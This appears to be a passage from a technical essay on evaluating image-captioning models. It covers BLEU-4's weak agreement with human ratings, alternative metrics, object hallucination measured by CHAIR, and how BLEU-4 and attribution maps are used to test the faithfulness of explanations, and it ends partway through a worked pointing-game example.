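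The models probably outscored people on BLEU-4 because they wrote very typical sentences. In an early version of Vinyals and colleagues' model, the top-ranked caption was a sentence from the training set 80% of the time. A typical sentence tends to share more short phrases with five other people's captions than a caption in one person's own wording does.

Anderson and colleagues measured the disagreement. The challenge organisers had collected 255,000 human judgements, and the analysis covered 15 machine entries plus the human captions. The correlation between an entry's BLEU-4 score and the share of its captions rated at least as good as a human's was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The correlation was 0.58 for judges' ratings of correctness and −0.63 for their ratings of detail, so entries with more detailed captions tended to have lower BLEU-4 scores.

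It is easy to read too much into the correlation of 0.05, because with only 16 points, one extreme point can change a correlation a lot. The human captions were such a point, since the judges ranked them far ahead and BLEU-4 ranked them near the bottom. BLEU-4 and the judges may well agree better on the machine entries alone. But BLEU-4 also failed to pick out the judges' five favourite machine entries, so the human captions can't fully explain the low correlation.

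### What other metrics change

Researchers have proposed dozens of replacements. Five of them illustrate the main ideas.

METEOR, which also comes from machine translation, matches words in the caption to words in a reference, including synonyms, paraphrases and different endings of the same word. It combines precision with recall, so omissions lower the score, and the score also drops when the matched words are scattered. Even so, with five references, the best machine entry of 2015 scored nearly the same as human captions (0.254 for the machine, 0.252 for humans).

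Like BLEU, CIDEr compares runs of one to four words, but it weights each run by how rare it is across the dataset, so "standing on top of a" counts for little and "giraffe" for a lot. Because the weights come from the dataset, the same caption and references can get a different score when the rest of the dataset changes.

Anderson and colleagues' SPICE metric uses a parser to turn captions into lists of objects, attributes and relations, such as "girl", "girl is young" and "girl on court". It then measures how well the caption's list matches the combined list from the reference captions. The score doesn't measure grammar, so an ungrammatical caption can do well if the parser still extracts the right facts.

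CLIPScore (2021) needs no reference captions. CLIP, a pair of networks, turns the image and the caption into vectors, and the score depends on how closely the vectors align. *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Ahmadi and Agrawal in which metrics of this kind detected captions that didn't fit the image but not captions that were implausible as sentences.

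The newest approach is to train a multimodal language model as a judge. *EXPERT* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write about 42,000 explanations of existing human ratings of captions, covering fluency, relevance and descriptiveness, and then trained LLaVA-1.5 to output a score followed by an explanation. For a photograph of one dog chasing a frisbee with the caption "Three dogs are running in a field", the model produced a score of 0.29 (people had given it 0.33) and an explanation that covered both the wrong count and the missing frisbee. Its most common serious error is scoring captions too low for lacking detail. Because the model generates the explanation after the score, the explanation may justify the score without describing how the model arrived at it.

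### Agreement with human ratings

Berger and colleagues tested 20 metrics on several collections of human ratings. The first five columns of the table show how each metric's scores for single captions correlate with people's ratings. Flickr8k-Expert has 5,822 captions rated by a small group of native speakers, and many of the captions were written for a different image. Flickr8k-CF has crowd workers' yes-or-no answers about whether a caption fits. The other three collections include captions written by models. The last column covers about 4,300 pairs, each with a model's caption and a version corrected by a person. It gives the share of pairs in which the metric scored the corrected version higher, so guessing would give 50%. The EXPERT figures come from Kim and colleagues.

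| Metric | Flickr8k-Expert | Flickr8k-CF | Composite | THumB | Polaris | Corrected captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.308 | 0.169 | 0.306 | 0.104 | 0.462 | 49.8% |
| METEOR | 0.418 | 0.223 | 0.390 | 0.185 | 0.512 | 66.3% |
| CIDEr | 0.439 | 0.246 | 0.375 | 0.224 | 0.521 | 54.3% |
| SPICE | 0.449 | 0.244 | 0.404 | 0.210 | 0.509 | 67.6% |
| CLIPScore | 0.514 | 0.344 | 0.538 | 0.319 | 0.515 | 80.8% |
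| EXPERT | 0.567 | 0.393 | 0.650 | – | 0.611 | – |

BLEU-4 comes last in every column, although its deficit varies. On Polaris it isn't far behind CLIPScore. (EXPERT has an advantage there, because Kim and colleagues trained it on other ratings from the same collection.)

The most damaging result is in the last column: when a person fixes the errors in a caption, BLEU-4 scores the fixed version higher no more often than chance. Versions of BLEU that stop at shorter runs of words do slightly better, at 51.8% for up to three words, 54.9% for up to two and 56.0% for single words. This may be because corrections break up stock phrases that models and references share, which reduces matches most for the longest runs.

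BLEU-4 does much better when the error is large. In another test, Berger and colleagues used each metric to score two human captions, one of which belonged to a different image. BLEU-4 scored the right one higher 92.3% of the time. When both captions came from models, it gave the higher score to the one people preferred only 57.3% of the time.

Even these correlations depend on how the scoring program handles single captions. Anderson and colleagues reported a correlation of only 0.14 between BLEU-4 and the expert ratings of Flickr8k captions, less than half of Berger and colleagues' 0.308. The two papers' figures for METEOR, CIDEr and SPICE agree to two decimal places, so the difference probably lies in how each program calculated BLEU-4. The most likely cause is the treatment of captions with no matching four-word run. If a program scores all of these captions as zero, BLEU-4 can't rank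 them, but the COCO toolkit adds a tiny constant that leaves them ranked by their shorter matches. People's ratings correlated with each other at 0.73, well above either figure for BLEU-4.

SPICE has a similar problem with ties, which are common because it counts only a handful of facts in a short caption. Anderson and colleagues counted ties as correct in their 2016 test, where SPICE was the best metric at choosing between two machine-generated captions, agreeing with people 68.2% of the time. In Berger and colleagues' test it was the worst, at 49.5%.

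### Objects that are not in the picture

A wrong colour is a small error compared with a hallucinated object, which is one the caption names but the image does not contain. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) compares two models' captions of the same photograph. The first was "a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. The second, "a woman is talking on a cell phone", was correct, yet it had a CIDEr score of 0.54, lower than the first caption's 0.87.

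They didn't report BLEU-4, but it can also easily score a false caption above a correct one. If the only reference were "a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting outside", the false caption with the bench would score 0.71 and the correct one 0.46. The false caption matches a longer stretch of the reference, and the correct one also loses points for being short.

To count these errors directly, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). A program finds every word in a caption that refers to one of COCO's 80 object categories, using a list of synonyms that maps "player" to "person", for example. It then checks each object against a list of what the image contains and computes two rates:

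$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The list of objects in the image combines COCO's object labels with the objects named in the reference captions, because each source misses some objects. COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, so a caption that correctly mentions a table might be marked wrong if only the labels were used. People also often leave objects out of their captions. Using only one source made the measured hallucination rate too high.

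Rohrbach and colleagues used CHAIR to test whether better scores meant that captions named fewer objects that were not in the image. They tested five captioning models, each in two versions, one with ordinary training and one with further training that directly rewarded a high CIDEr score.

| Model | CIDEr, ordinary training | CIDEr, trained for CIDEr | Captions with a hallucinated object, ordinary | Same, trained for CIDEr |
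|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

CIDEr rose for all five models, while hallucination rose for three, stayed the same for one and fell for one. When developers trained a sixth model to write captions that another network couldn't distinguish from human ones, its CIDEr fell from 100.4 to 79.3 and its hallucination fell from 10.7% to 8.2%. Human evaluators had found its captions about as good as before that training.

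Under ordinary training, models with higher CIDEr scores mostly hallucinated less, but the link was weak for single captions. For TopDown, the correlation between a caption's score and the absence of hallucination was 0.19 with CIDEr, 0.17 with METEOR and 0.22 with SPICE. Adding CHAIR to CIDEr slightly raised the correlation with people's ratings, from 0.28 to 0.32.

Overlap metrics may miss these errors partly because hallucinated objects often come from common phrases. These phrases are common in reference captions too, so a caption can name an object that isn't in the image and still match most of the wording around it. In nearly every model, the most frequently hallucinated object was the dining table, often after words such as "sitting" or "top". Rohrbach and colleagues trained one network to predict words from the preceding words alone and another to predict objects from the image alone.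 When a model wrote "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture without a fork, "fork" was the language network's top prediction but was missing from the image network's top predictions. Across several versions of TopDown, those that hallucinated more tended to make errors that matched the language network's predictions.

### Long descriptions by multimodal language models

All of these captioners wrote one short sentence, averaging about nine words in Rohrbach and colleagues' study. A multimodal language model may write a paragraph, which BLEU-4 can score low simply because it is long. Suppose a model writes an accurate 100-word description of the man under the bridge that contains the 13-word reference in full. Because of clipping, at most 13 of the 100 words can match. The four precisions are then 13/100, 12/99, 11/98 and 10/97, and the score is 0.12, compared with 0.84 for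 the one-sentence caption about a horse in a red shirt.

More words would match with five references, but COCO's references are single sentences, and no number of them will cover a paragraph well. Asking the model for one short sentence avoids the mismatch, but then the test no longer covers the long description. The correlations with human ratings don't help much either, because researchers collected most of those ratings for short captions.

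Recent work on hallucination in long descriptions often uses CHAIR. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) applies it to descriptions of 500 random COCO images, with a limit of 512 tokens each. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses the same limit and asks the model to describe each image in detail.

$\text{CHAIR}_s$ also rises as captions get longer, even if the error rate per object stays the same. If each object a model mentions has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, a caption with three objects has a 14% chance of containing a hallucination, and one with twelve has a 46% chance. $\text{CHAIR}_i$ would stay at 5%, so it is fairer for comparing models whose captions differ in length.

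A model can also lower both rates by describing less of the image. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) adds a recall score to guard against this, measuring the share of the objects in the image that the description mentions. However, it describes taking the list of true objects from COCO's labels alone, a practice that inflated the rates in Rohrbach and colleagues' study.

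CHAIR also covers only 80 object categories. Postboxes aren't among them, so a caption could mention one that isn't in the image without raising either rate. CHAIR doesn't check colours, counts or relations, and a long description gives a model many more chances to get those wrong.

### Why papers still report BLEU-4

BLEU-4 remains in use despite its many known faults. Berger and colleagues examined 314 captioning papers from 15 conferences and journals up to 2024. They found 71 automatic metrics, but five have dominated since 2015: BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE (which measures overlap, like BLEU, but was designed for summaries), CIDEr and SPICE. The share of metrics based on word overlap has started to fall in recent years, mainly because researchers now use other metrics alongside them.

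Berger and colleagues think researchers reuse the metrics in earlier papers, typically four or five at a time, because few can keep up with all 71. Reporting several of these metrics provides less evidence than it appears to. In the 2015 challenge, BLEU-4 and CIDEr scores had a correlation of 0.87. When Berger and colleagues fitted the best weighted combination of the five usual metrics, it agreed with the Flickr8k experts no better than CIDEr alone. A combination selected automatically from a wider range of metrics did better than any single metric on all five rating collections, and it did not include BLEU-4.

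Automatic metrics have also displaced human evaluation. Every paper in the survey from 2010 to 2014 included human evaluation, but only 94 of the 314 papers from the whole period did. Of those 94, 19 reported whether their differences were statistically significant, and 6 reported how well the raters agreed. Chen and colleagues warned in 2015 that only human judgements could show whether new models were improving or just overfitting to a metric.

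Still, there are good reasons to keep reporting BLEU-4. It runs on an ordinary computer, whereas EXPERT needs a model with 13 billion parameters and takes much longer if it also has to write its explanations. The same captions, references and settings always give the same BLEU-4 score, and a reader who doubts a figure can count the matches by hand, which nobody can do with CLIPScore. Scores from a model on a company's server are harder still to check, because the company can change or withdraw the model. Berger and colleagues left such metrics out of their tests for lack of public access.

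BLEU-4 also lets researchers compare new results with a decade of old ones. A researcher who wants to know whether a captioner beats one from 2016 may have only the usual metrics to compare, because the older paper reports nothing else and its captions may be lost. The comparison works only if the settings match, and a lead of a point or two is weak evidence of which captions people would prefer. But a sudden drop of ten points between two versions of the same model usually means that something has broken.

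## Using BLEU-4 in a study of explanations

Researchers who study explanations of captioning models use BLEU-4 for several purposes, and the same figure means something different in each.

| Use | What BLEU-4 compares | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance, reported beside a separate score for the explanation | The model's captions with human captions | The model writes typical captions |
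| Check on training that uses explanations | Captions before and after the training, each with human captions | The training did not reduce the overlap |
| Measure of change in a masking test | The caption for a masked image with the original caption, or with human captions | The mask left most of the wording intact |
| Weight for word maps | The caption with and without one word, each with human captions | Removing the word costs a lot of overlap |
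| Score for an explanation written as a sentence | The model's explanation with a human one | The explanation resembles what a person would write |

Of these uses of BLEU-4, only the masking test bears directly on faithfulness, because it alone changes the model's input and measures the effect on its output.

### Task performance beside a score for the map

An explanation method that runs on a finished captioning model doesn't change the captions, so the model's BLEU-4 score is the same whichever method is used. The score can't help anyone choose between methods, but it can help readers decide whether the model is worth explaining. In *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested their explanation method on a small captioner built on a frozen copy of CLIP. One version had a BLEU-4 of 31.8 on the 0-to-100 scale, compared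 with 36.2 for an established captioner. This result supports their claim that the small model is a fair stand-in for the models people use, but it isn't evidence about the quality of the explanation maps.

BLEU-4 matters more when a study retrains the captioning model to improve its explanations. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2020) did this in *Debiased-CAM for bias-agnostic faithful visual explanations of deep convolutional networks*. They wanted to train models whose Grad-CAM maps stay the same when a picture is blurred, because the map for a blurred picture often marks different places from the map for the sharp one. Cameras blur pictures by accident, and people blur them to protect privacy.

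The study's captioner had the *Show and Tell* design, with a newer image encoder (Inception v3) and an LSTM decoder. The study used 123,287 COCO images, two-thirds of them for training, and blurred the images at five levels. The width of the blur, $\sigma$, ranged from 1, which is barely visible, to 32. At 32, people in a pilot for another part of the study often couldn't recognise the scene.

Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of model. The regular model was trained only on sharp images. The fine-tuned models were trained further on blurred images. The debiased models had the same further training, but were also trained to reproduce the Grad-CAM map that the regular model gives for the sharp version of each picture. The training penalised the average squared difference between the two maps. Zhang and colleagues built the Grad-CAM calculation into the network as a set of fixed layers,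 so that training could adjust the weights underneath to reduce errors in the map. Some models trained on one blur level at a time and others on many. The debiased model for many levels was also trained to estimate how blurred each picture was.

BLEU-4 measured the captions. For the maps, Zhang and colleagues used a score that they call "CAM Faithfulness" (CAM stands for class activation map). It is the Pearson correlation

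$$r = \frac{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)(u_i-\bar u)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)^2}}$$

where $m_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ in the map for the blurred picture, $u_i$ is its score in the regular model's map for the sharp picture, and the bars mark averages. Two maps with the same pattern have a correlation of 1, and unrelated maps have one near 0.

The table shows how each retrained captioner differed from the regular one at the same level of blur. The first number in each cell is the change in BLEU-4 and the second is the change in the map correlation.

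| Captioner | σ = 1 | σ = 8 | σ = 16 | σ = 24 | σ = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, one blur level | +15% / +38% | −2% / +47% | −3% / +82% | 0% / +73% | −6% / +113% |
| Fine-tuned, many levels | −20% / −13% | −1% / +5% | +13% / +39% | +27% / +72% | +38% / +124% |
| Debiased, one blur level | +9% / +69% | 0% / +113% | +9% / +132% | +11% / +157% | +5% / +224% |
| Debiased, many levels | −19% / +10% | −2% / +40% | +13% / +89% | +29% / +128% | +41% / +207% |

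The gain of 224% is less impressive than it looks, because the map correlation was low even for the regular model at $\sigma = 1$. All the captioners performed poorly at every level of blur. A rise of 224% would take a correlation from 0.10 to 0.32, which is still weak. Zhang and colleagues plot the absolute values of both scores but tabulate only the relative changes. The 41% rise in BLEU-4 is open to the same doubt, since it could be a rise from about 0.05 to 0.07.

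The two scores also rank the captioners differently. At the strongest blur, the debiased model trained on one level had the best maps by this measure but gained only 5% in BLEU-4. The fine-tuned model trained on many levels gained 38% in BLEU-4, though its maps improved much less. Using BLEU-4 to pick the model with the most stable maps would therefore have led to the wrong choice.

### The same training on image classifiers

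Zhang and colleagues ran similar experiments on classifiers, measuring task performance by the area under the precision-recall curve instead of BLEU-4. They used ImageNette, which has 13,395 images in ten classes, and NTCIR-12, which has 44,902 pictures from wearable cameras, labelled with 21 daily activities. The table compares the results on these datasets with captioning at the strongest blur. The first number is the change in task performance and the second is the change in the map correlation.

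| Model | ImageNette | NTCIR-12 | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, one blur level | +21% / +21% | +22% / +15% | −6% / +113% |
| Fine-tuned, many levels | +29% / +20% | +140% / +44% | +38% / +124% |
| Debiased, one blur level | +49% / +71% | +267% / +229% | +5% / +224% |
| Debiased, many levels | +45% / +63% | +302% / +181% | +41% / +207% |

On both classification tasks, training on the maps improved predictions much more than fine-tuning did. On captions, it added almost nothing for the models trained on many levels, whose gains in BLEU-4 were 41% and 38%. The captioner may not have recognised objects any better. Or it may have, but the improvement barely raised BLEU-4, since getting one object right may change only one word of a caption.

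Zhang and colleagues also shifted the colours of the wearable-camera pictures towards orange or blue. This experiment shows even more clearly that a model's maps can change while its task performance stays almost the same. Fine-tuning on shifted pictures left performance within 2% of the regular model's, but the map correlation fell at every shift, by between 5% and 13% for most of them. The model fine-tuned on many shifts lost 1% of its performance on pictures with normal colours and 16% of its map correlation.

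Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the captioning maps were so unstable, even under a blur that people would barely notice. Captioning is much harder than classification, and the training signal for the maps may fade as it passes back through the LSTM. This design takes in the image only before the first word, so the signal from the tenth word has to travel back through every earlier step. If each step halved the signal, about a thousandth of it would be left after ten steps.

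The fading signal could explain why map training helps less than it might, but not why the regular model's correlation was low at $\sigma = 1$, because that model had no map training. Fading gradients could still make its Grad-CAM maps noisy. The difficulty of the task doesn't fully explain the low correlation either, since a model can be bad at a task and still rely on the same regions every time. Captioning adds another cause, since a slight blur may change the wording of the caption, and maps that explain different words need not match. Computing both maps for the same fixed words would show how much of the instability comes from this.

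### Map agreement and faithfulness

Zhang and colleagues measure map agreement, the similarity between two attribution maps, and call it faithfulness. Map agreement would measure faithfulness only if the map for the sharp picture also correctly explained how the model handles the blurred one. There is no reason to assume it does, because the model receives different pixels and may use them differently.

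Imagine blurring the hydrant photograph until the hydrant is a red smudge. The captioning model still writes "hydrant", but now mostly because of the mown grass. Suppose the picture has four regions, and the maps give them these scores:

| Map | Hydrant | Grass | Sky | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp picture | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Blurred picture | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The correlation between the two maps is −0.21, so the second map would count as very unfaithful, even though both maps correctly show what the model used. A map for the blurred picture that wrongly marked the smudge would have a correlation of 1 with the first map.

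Zhang and colleagues accept that the map for a blurred picture represents what is important to the network in that picture, but they object that it doesn't match people's expectations and can mislead them. In one of their examples, the regular model's map for the label "fish" marks a man instead of the fish he is with. A user will probably conclude that this map is a bad explanation, even if the blur had made the fish unrecognisable and the map accurately shows that the model relied on the man. In that case, the model had a bad reason for its label, which someone checking the model would want to know.

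The best argument for debiased training is that it changes the model as well as its explanation. The added layers still compute Grad-CAM from the network's own activations and gradients, and they have no trainable weights that could produce the desired map directly. The classifiers also became more accurate on blurred pictures, which suggests that they had learned to find the fish. I find that plausible for the classifiers.

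The results for the captioners support the argument much less, because their maps became much more similar to the sharp-picture maps while their BLEU-4 scores were barely higher than the fine-tuned models' scores.

Training on maps can also fail because it rewards the network for any arrangement of activations and gradients that produces the desired map, whether or not the words depend on the marked region. Map agreement can't detect this failure, but a masking test on the blurred pictures would. If the debiased model's map marks the smudge and the model uses it, covering the smudge should lower the probability of "hydrant" more than covering the grass does.

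Map agreement is still worth measuring, as long as it is reported as map agreement. If an invisible change to the picture completely changes the map but leaves the caption and its probabilities the same, the map is suspect. But readers need to check which quantity "faithfulness" refers to in a table of results. Kibria and colleagues found that researchers evaluate explanations of multimodal models in largely unsystematic and inconsistent ways.

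Zhang and colleagues also asked people about their maps, but only for the ImageNette classifier. In the first of two studies, 32 participants rated the plausibility of each map, meaning how well it represented the image's label, on a scale of 1 to 10. For blurred pictures, the sharp-picture map averaged 7.83, the debiased maps between 6.00 and 7.21, and the regular model's maps between 3.05 and 4.98. The choice of images favoured a clear result, because Zhang and colleagues picked ten pictures whose sharp maps fitted the label and whose maps under strong blur were visibly off target.

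In the second study, other participants saw a blurred picture with one map and judged what the picture showed. The type of map strongly affected how helpful they found it. It had a much weaker effect on whether they named the object correctly (p = 0.04), which did not meet the strict threshold of 0.001 that Zhang and colleagues had set. These results don't show how people would judge maps for captions, where a map may have to explain a verb or a whole sentence.

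### Checking that training has not damaged the captions

Researchers who use explanations to train a captioning model, as Sun and colleagues did, need to know whether the captions got worse. BLEU-4 is fairly well suited to this because it is most reliable for comparing closely related versions of one model.

The effect of map training should be measured against a fine-tuned model that had the same blurred images but no map training. In the captioning study, the debiased model trained on many levels of blur scored 19% below the regular model at the slightest blur, and the fine-tuned model scored 20% below, so the loss came from training on many levels rather than from map training. Among models trained on one level, the debiased version gained 9% and the fine-tuned version 15%, so map training may have lowered the score by about 5%.

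A steady BLEU-4 score is weaker evidence than a falling one, because BLEU-4 can miss an increase in hallucinated objects. It makes sense to report CHAIR as well, and to decide before training how large a drop in BLEU-4 would count as damage. An unchanged BLEU-4 score doesn't show that the explanations improved.

### BLEU-4 as the score in a masking test

The most direct way to use BLEU-4 in a masking test is to score each regenerated caption with the model's original caption as the only reference. If the model always picks the most likely token, the caption for the unmasked picture scores 1, and a lower score after masking means the wording has changed.

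Suppose the original caption is "a red fire hydrant sitting in the grass in a field". The table gives BLEU-4 scores, with and without add-one smoothing, for five captions that the model might write for masked versions of the photograph.

| New caption | BLEU-4 | With add-one smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| "a red fire engine sitting in the grass in a field" | 0.702 | 0.733 |
| "a red fire hydrant sitting in this grass in a field" | 0.702 | 0.733 |
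| "a red fire hydrant sitting in the grass in a park" | 0.893 | 0.902 |
| "a fire hydrant in a grassy field" | 0 | 0.188 |
| "a field with trees in the background" | 0 | 0.170 |

Losing the hydrant from the caption lowers BLEU-4 exactly as much as replacing "the" with "this". Replacing "field" lowers it much less, but only because "field" is the last word.

The last two rows show a more serious problem for a masking test. Although the fourth caption still mentions the hydrant and the field, and the fifth does not mention the hydrant, both score 0. With smoothing, their scores differ by only 0.018. The fourth caption's score drops because it is reworded and because BLEU-4 penalizes short captions.

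These accidents can reverse a comparison between maps. Suppose covering the hydrant makes the model write "fire engine", which lowers BLEU-4 by 0.298, and covering a strip of sky makes it write the fourth caption, which lowers BLEU-4 by 1. A map that ranks the sky first then scores better than a map that ranks the hydrant first.

Harmless rewording can happen under any mask, so some of its effect on BLEU-4 would average out over thousands of images, and a large difference between two maps could still show up in the average. But the rewording may not be evenly spread, because scattered holes can disturb the sentence more than one compact mask does. The test therefore still needs random masks of the same shape.

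The tester also needs to know the lowest score the test can reach. A captioning model still writes a caption for a blank picture, and that caption may well contain phrases like "sitting in the" or "in a field". The tester should therefore compare scores on masked pictures with the score for a blank one as well as with 1.

### The original caption or human captions as references

Some testers might prefer to score the new captions against human ones, as in an ordinary BLEU-4 evaluation. This measures whether the mask made the caption worse rather than how much the caption changed, and the two can differ because a mask can make a caption better.

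Suppose the only reference for the photograph is a person's description, "a red fire hydrant in a field". The model's original caption scores 0.339 against it, because the reference doesn't mention sitting or grass. When the tester covers the grass around the hydrant, the model writes "a red fire hydrant in a field", and the score rises to 1. If the original caption is the reference instead, the score falls from 1 to 0.336. Only this second comparison shows that the mask removed the evidence for part of the original caption.

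Wrong captions cause a more serious problem. A captioner might call a red postbox a fire hydrant because of the mown grass around it, and a faithful map would highlight the grass. If covering the grass lets the model recognise the postbox, its caption will move closer to the human ones and its BLEU-4 score may rise. A deletion test that treats a falling score as success would then rate the map poorly because it highlighted the cause of the error.

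If a caption scores zero against the human references before the image is masked, its score can't fall, whatever the mask hides. The model's original caption is therefore a better reference for studying what the model used. Human references are useful for other questions, such as how well a captioner describes partly hidden scenes.

### When text is all there is

With either reference, BLEU-4 is a rougher measure than token probabilities because it misses any drop in probability too small to change the caption. If the tester can read the probabilities, fixed-prefix scoring is nearly always better.

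BLEU-4 has some merit for models that return only text. A reader can see which sequences of words disappeared, and the test doesn't need a second network, unlike a comparison by meaning.

Such a test could be modelled on one for machine translation, in which a tester deletes one word of the source sentence, translates the rest and measures how far BLEU falls. A source sentence fixes most of what its translation has to contain, so a large change in wording usually means that some content has changed. The analogy with captions is loose because a photograph doesn't determine which details the caption mentions, and the wording can change a great deal while the model's interpretation of the scene stays the same.

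For a single object, a simpler test that also needs only text is to check whether the new caption still contains "hydrant" or a synonym. Sun and colleagues did something similar when they counted missing object words. In the table of five captions, this check would pick out the first and the last, the two that no longer mention the hydrant. BLEU-4 can then be a secondary measure of how much the rest of the sentence changed.

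### Weighting the maps of individual words

Huang and colleagues tried BLEU-4 inside the explanation itself. Their method makes a map for each word, and they wanted to combine these maps into one for the whole caption. A plain average gives "the" as much influence as "hydrant". They proposed weighting each word by how much the caption's score drops without it:

$$M = \frac{\sum_t \alpha_t M_t}{\sum_t \alpha_t}, \qquad \alpha_t = s(c) - s(c \text{ without } w_t)$$

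$M_t$ is the map for word $t$, $c$ is the caption, and $s$ is its BLEU-4, CIDEr or METEOR score against human captions.

To compare the weights, they hid image patches in steps, starting with the highest-scoring 5% and ending with the whole image, then repeated the test starting with the lowest-scoring patches. They scored the results with RefCLIPScore, a version of CLIPScore that compares a caption with both the image and human captions. To their surprise, none of the three metrics did significantly better than the plain average.

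They suspect that a single word carries too little of a caption's meaning. For BLEU-4, a short calculation suggests a more basic reason, which is that the drop in score from removing a word doesn't reflect how much the word means. If the hydrant caption exactly matches its reference, removing "hydrant" lowers the score by 0.289, and so does removing "the". Removing "field" lowers it by only 0.095, about a third as much.

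The weights can also be negative. If the caption is "a red fire hydrant in a field" and the reference is "a fire hydrant in a field", removing "red" raises the score from 0.643 to 1. The map for "red" then has a weight of −0.357 and is subtracted from the total, even though "red" correctly describes the hydrant.

CIDEr gives rare words more weight, so it should have done better. It didn't, which suggests there are other causes as well. If the maps for different words mostly mark the same patches, all weighted averages of them will look similar. The test may also be too insensitive, because RefCLIPScore measures how good a caption is, not how probable the original words are under the model. Repeating the comparison with the log-likelihood of the original caption would help distinguish between these explanations.

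### Explanations that are sentences

Some models answer a question about a picture and then add a sentence explaining their answer. BLEU-4 can seem suited to scoring this explanation because it is short, it describes an image, and datasets supply human explanations to compare it with.

Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, describes a model that was shown an image of people on a tennis court. It answered that they were playing tennis and gave the explanation "They are holding tennis rackets". People found this convincing, but attribution maps suggested that the answer depended on the rackets, the players and the net, while the explanation depended only on the rackets.

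Suppose the human reference is "they are holding tennis rackets inside the court", an explanation from the dataset. If we ignore capital letters, the model's sentence scores 0.549, losing points only because it is short. "There is a net between the players" scores 0, although it would be closer to what the model used.

Even a better overlap metric than BLEU-4 could measure at most how plausible an explanation is, not whether it gives the model's reason for its answer. The person who wrote the reference for the answer "tennis" was explaining why that answer is right, and knew nothing about the model. If a different model gave the same answer for a different reason, the reference would be the same. The models also learn from human explanations, so a high score may only mean that they imitate those explanations well.

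Human ratings have the same limit, because they can show how convincing an explanation is but not how the model produced it. In the ratings that Ambsdorf reports, participants judged whether an explanation justified a correct answer, from "no" (0) to "yes" (1). Across three datasets, the best model's explanations averaged 68.5 out of 100, and the human explanations averaged 79.3.

Ambsdorf proposes testing faithfulness by comparing the evidence for the answer with the evidence for the explanation. One attribution method scores every part of the picture and every word of the question twice, once for each output. If $r_a$ and $r_e$ are the two sets of scores, his measure for the question is

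$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(r_a, r_e)\big)$$

He computes the same quantity for the picture and averages the two. Completely unrelated evidence scores 0.5, so a score of 0.6 is only 0.1 better than that.

In his view, a high score is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. He gives the example of two programs that each take a pair of numbers. One returns the second number, and the other returns 1 if the second number is nonzero and −1 if it is zero. Their attributions are identical because both programs depend only on the second number, but they use it differently.

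His other two measures resemble the insertion and deletion tests. They measure how the answer changes when the model receives only the parts of the input that mattered most for the explanation, or everything except those parts. If the explanation is faithful, those parts should be enough to keep the answer, and removing them should affect it.

To test the measures, Ambsdorf altered a model that has one module for answering questions and another for explaining the answers. The explaining module normally receives the question, the predicted answer, and the features that the answering module computed. Given "What sport are they playing?" and "tennis", it could write about rackets without using those features, just as a captioner can write "hydrant" after "a red fire" without using the image. He expected faithfulness to rise as he removed the question and answer from the module's input.

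On one dataset, the similarity of the evidence in the text rose step by step, but the similarity of the evidence in the picture didn't. On a second dataset, neither rose this way. The two measures based on removing inputs also didn't necessarily agree with the similarity score. These tests are still some way from settled, but unlike a comparison with a human sentence, they examine the model.

Ambsdorf also describes a test by Wiegreffe and others that needs no attribution maps. The tester adds more and more random noise to the input and tracks the quality of both the answers and the explanations. If both come from the same process, they should break down at about the same level of noise. Wiegreffe and others judge an explanation by how much it helps a second model predict the right answer. BLEU-4 would be a poor substitute for this measure, because an explaining module that has learned to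 write "they are holding" something can keep matching human sentences long after the answers have become guesses.

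## Comparing explanations with object locations and human judgement

Attribution maps have no references to compare against, as captions do. The nearest substitute is the location of the object that a word names. COCO already records where objects such as hydrants are, so researchers can check whether a captioning model's map for the word "hydrant" marks the hydrant. If it does, the map seems right. Researchers can also ask people to judge the map.

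Both checks measure plausibility. They bear on faithfulness only if the model used the object that people expect it to use.

### Two location scores

Sun and colleagues measure the share of a map's positive relevance that falls inside the object's box, and call it "correctness". If $E_{ij}$ is the map's score at pixel $(i,j)$ and $B$ is the set of pixels in the box, then

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in B}\max(E_{ij},0)}{\sum_{i,j}\max(E_{ij},0)}$$

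The other common score comes from the pointing game. The tester finds the highest point of each map and counts a hit if it lies inside the box:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}$$

A stricter version replaces the box with a mask that follows the object's outline.

Here is a map for "hydrant" on a 4-by-4 grid. The hydrant's box covers the four cells in bold.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
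|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0.1 | **0.3** | **0.6** | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | **0.4** | **0.2** | −0.3 |
| Row 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

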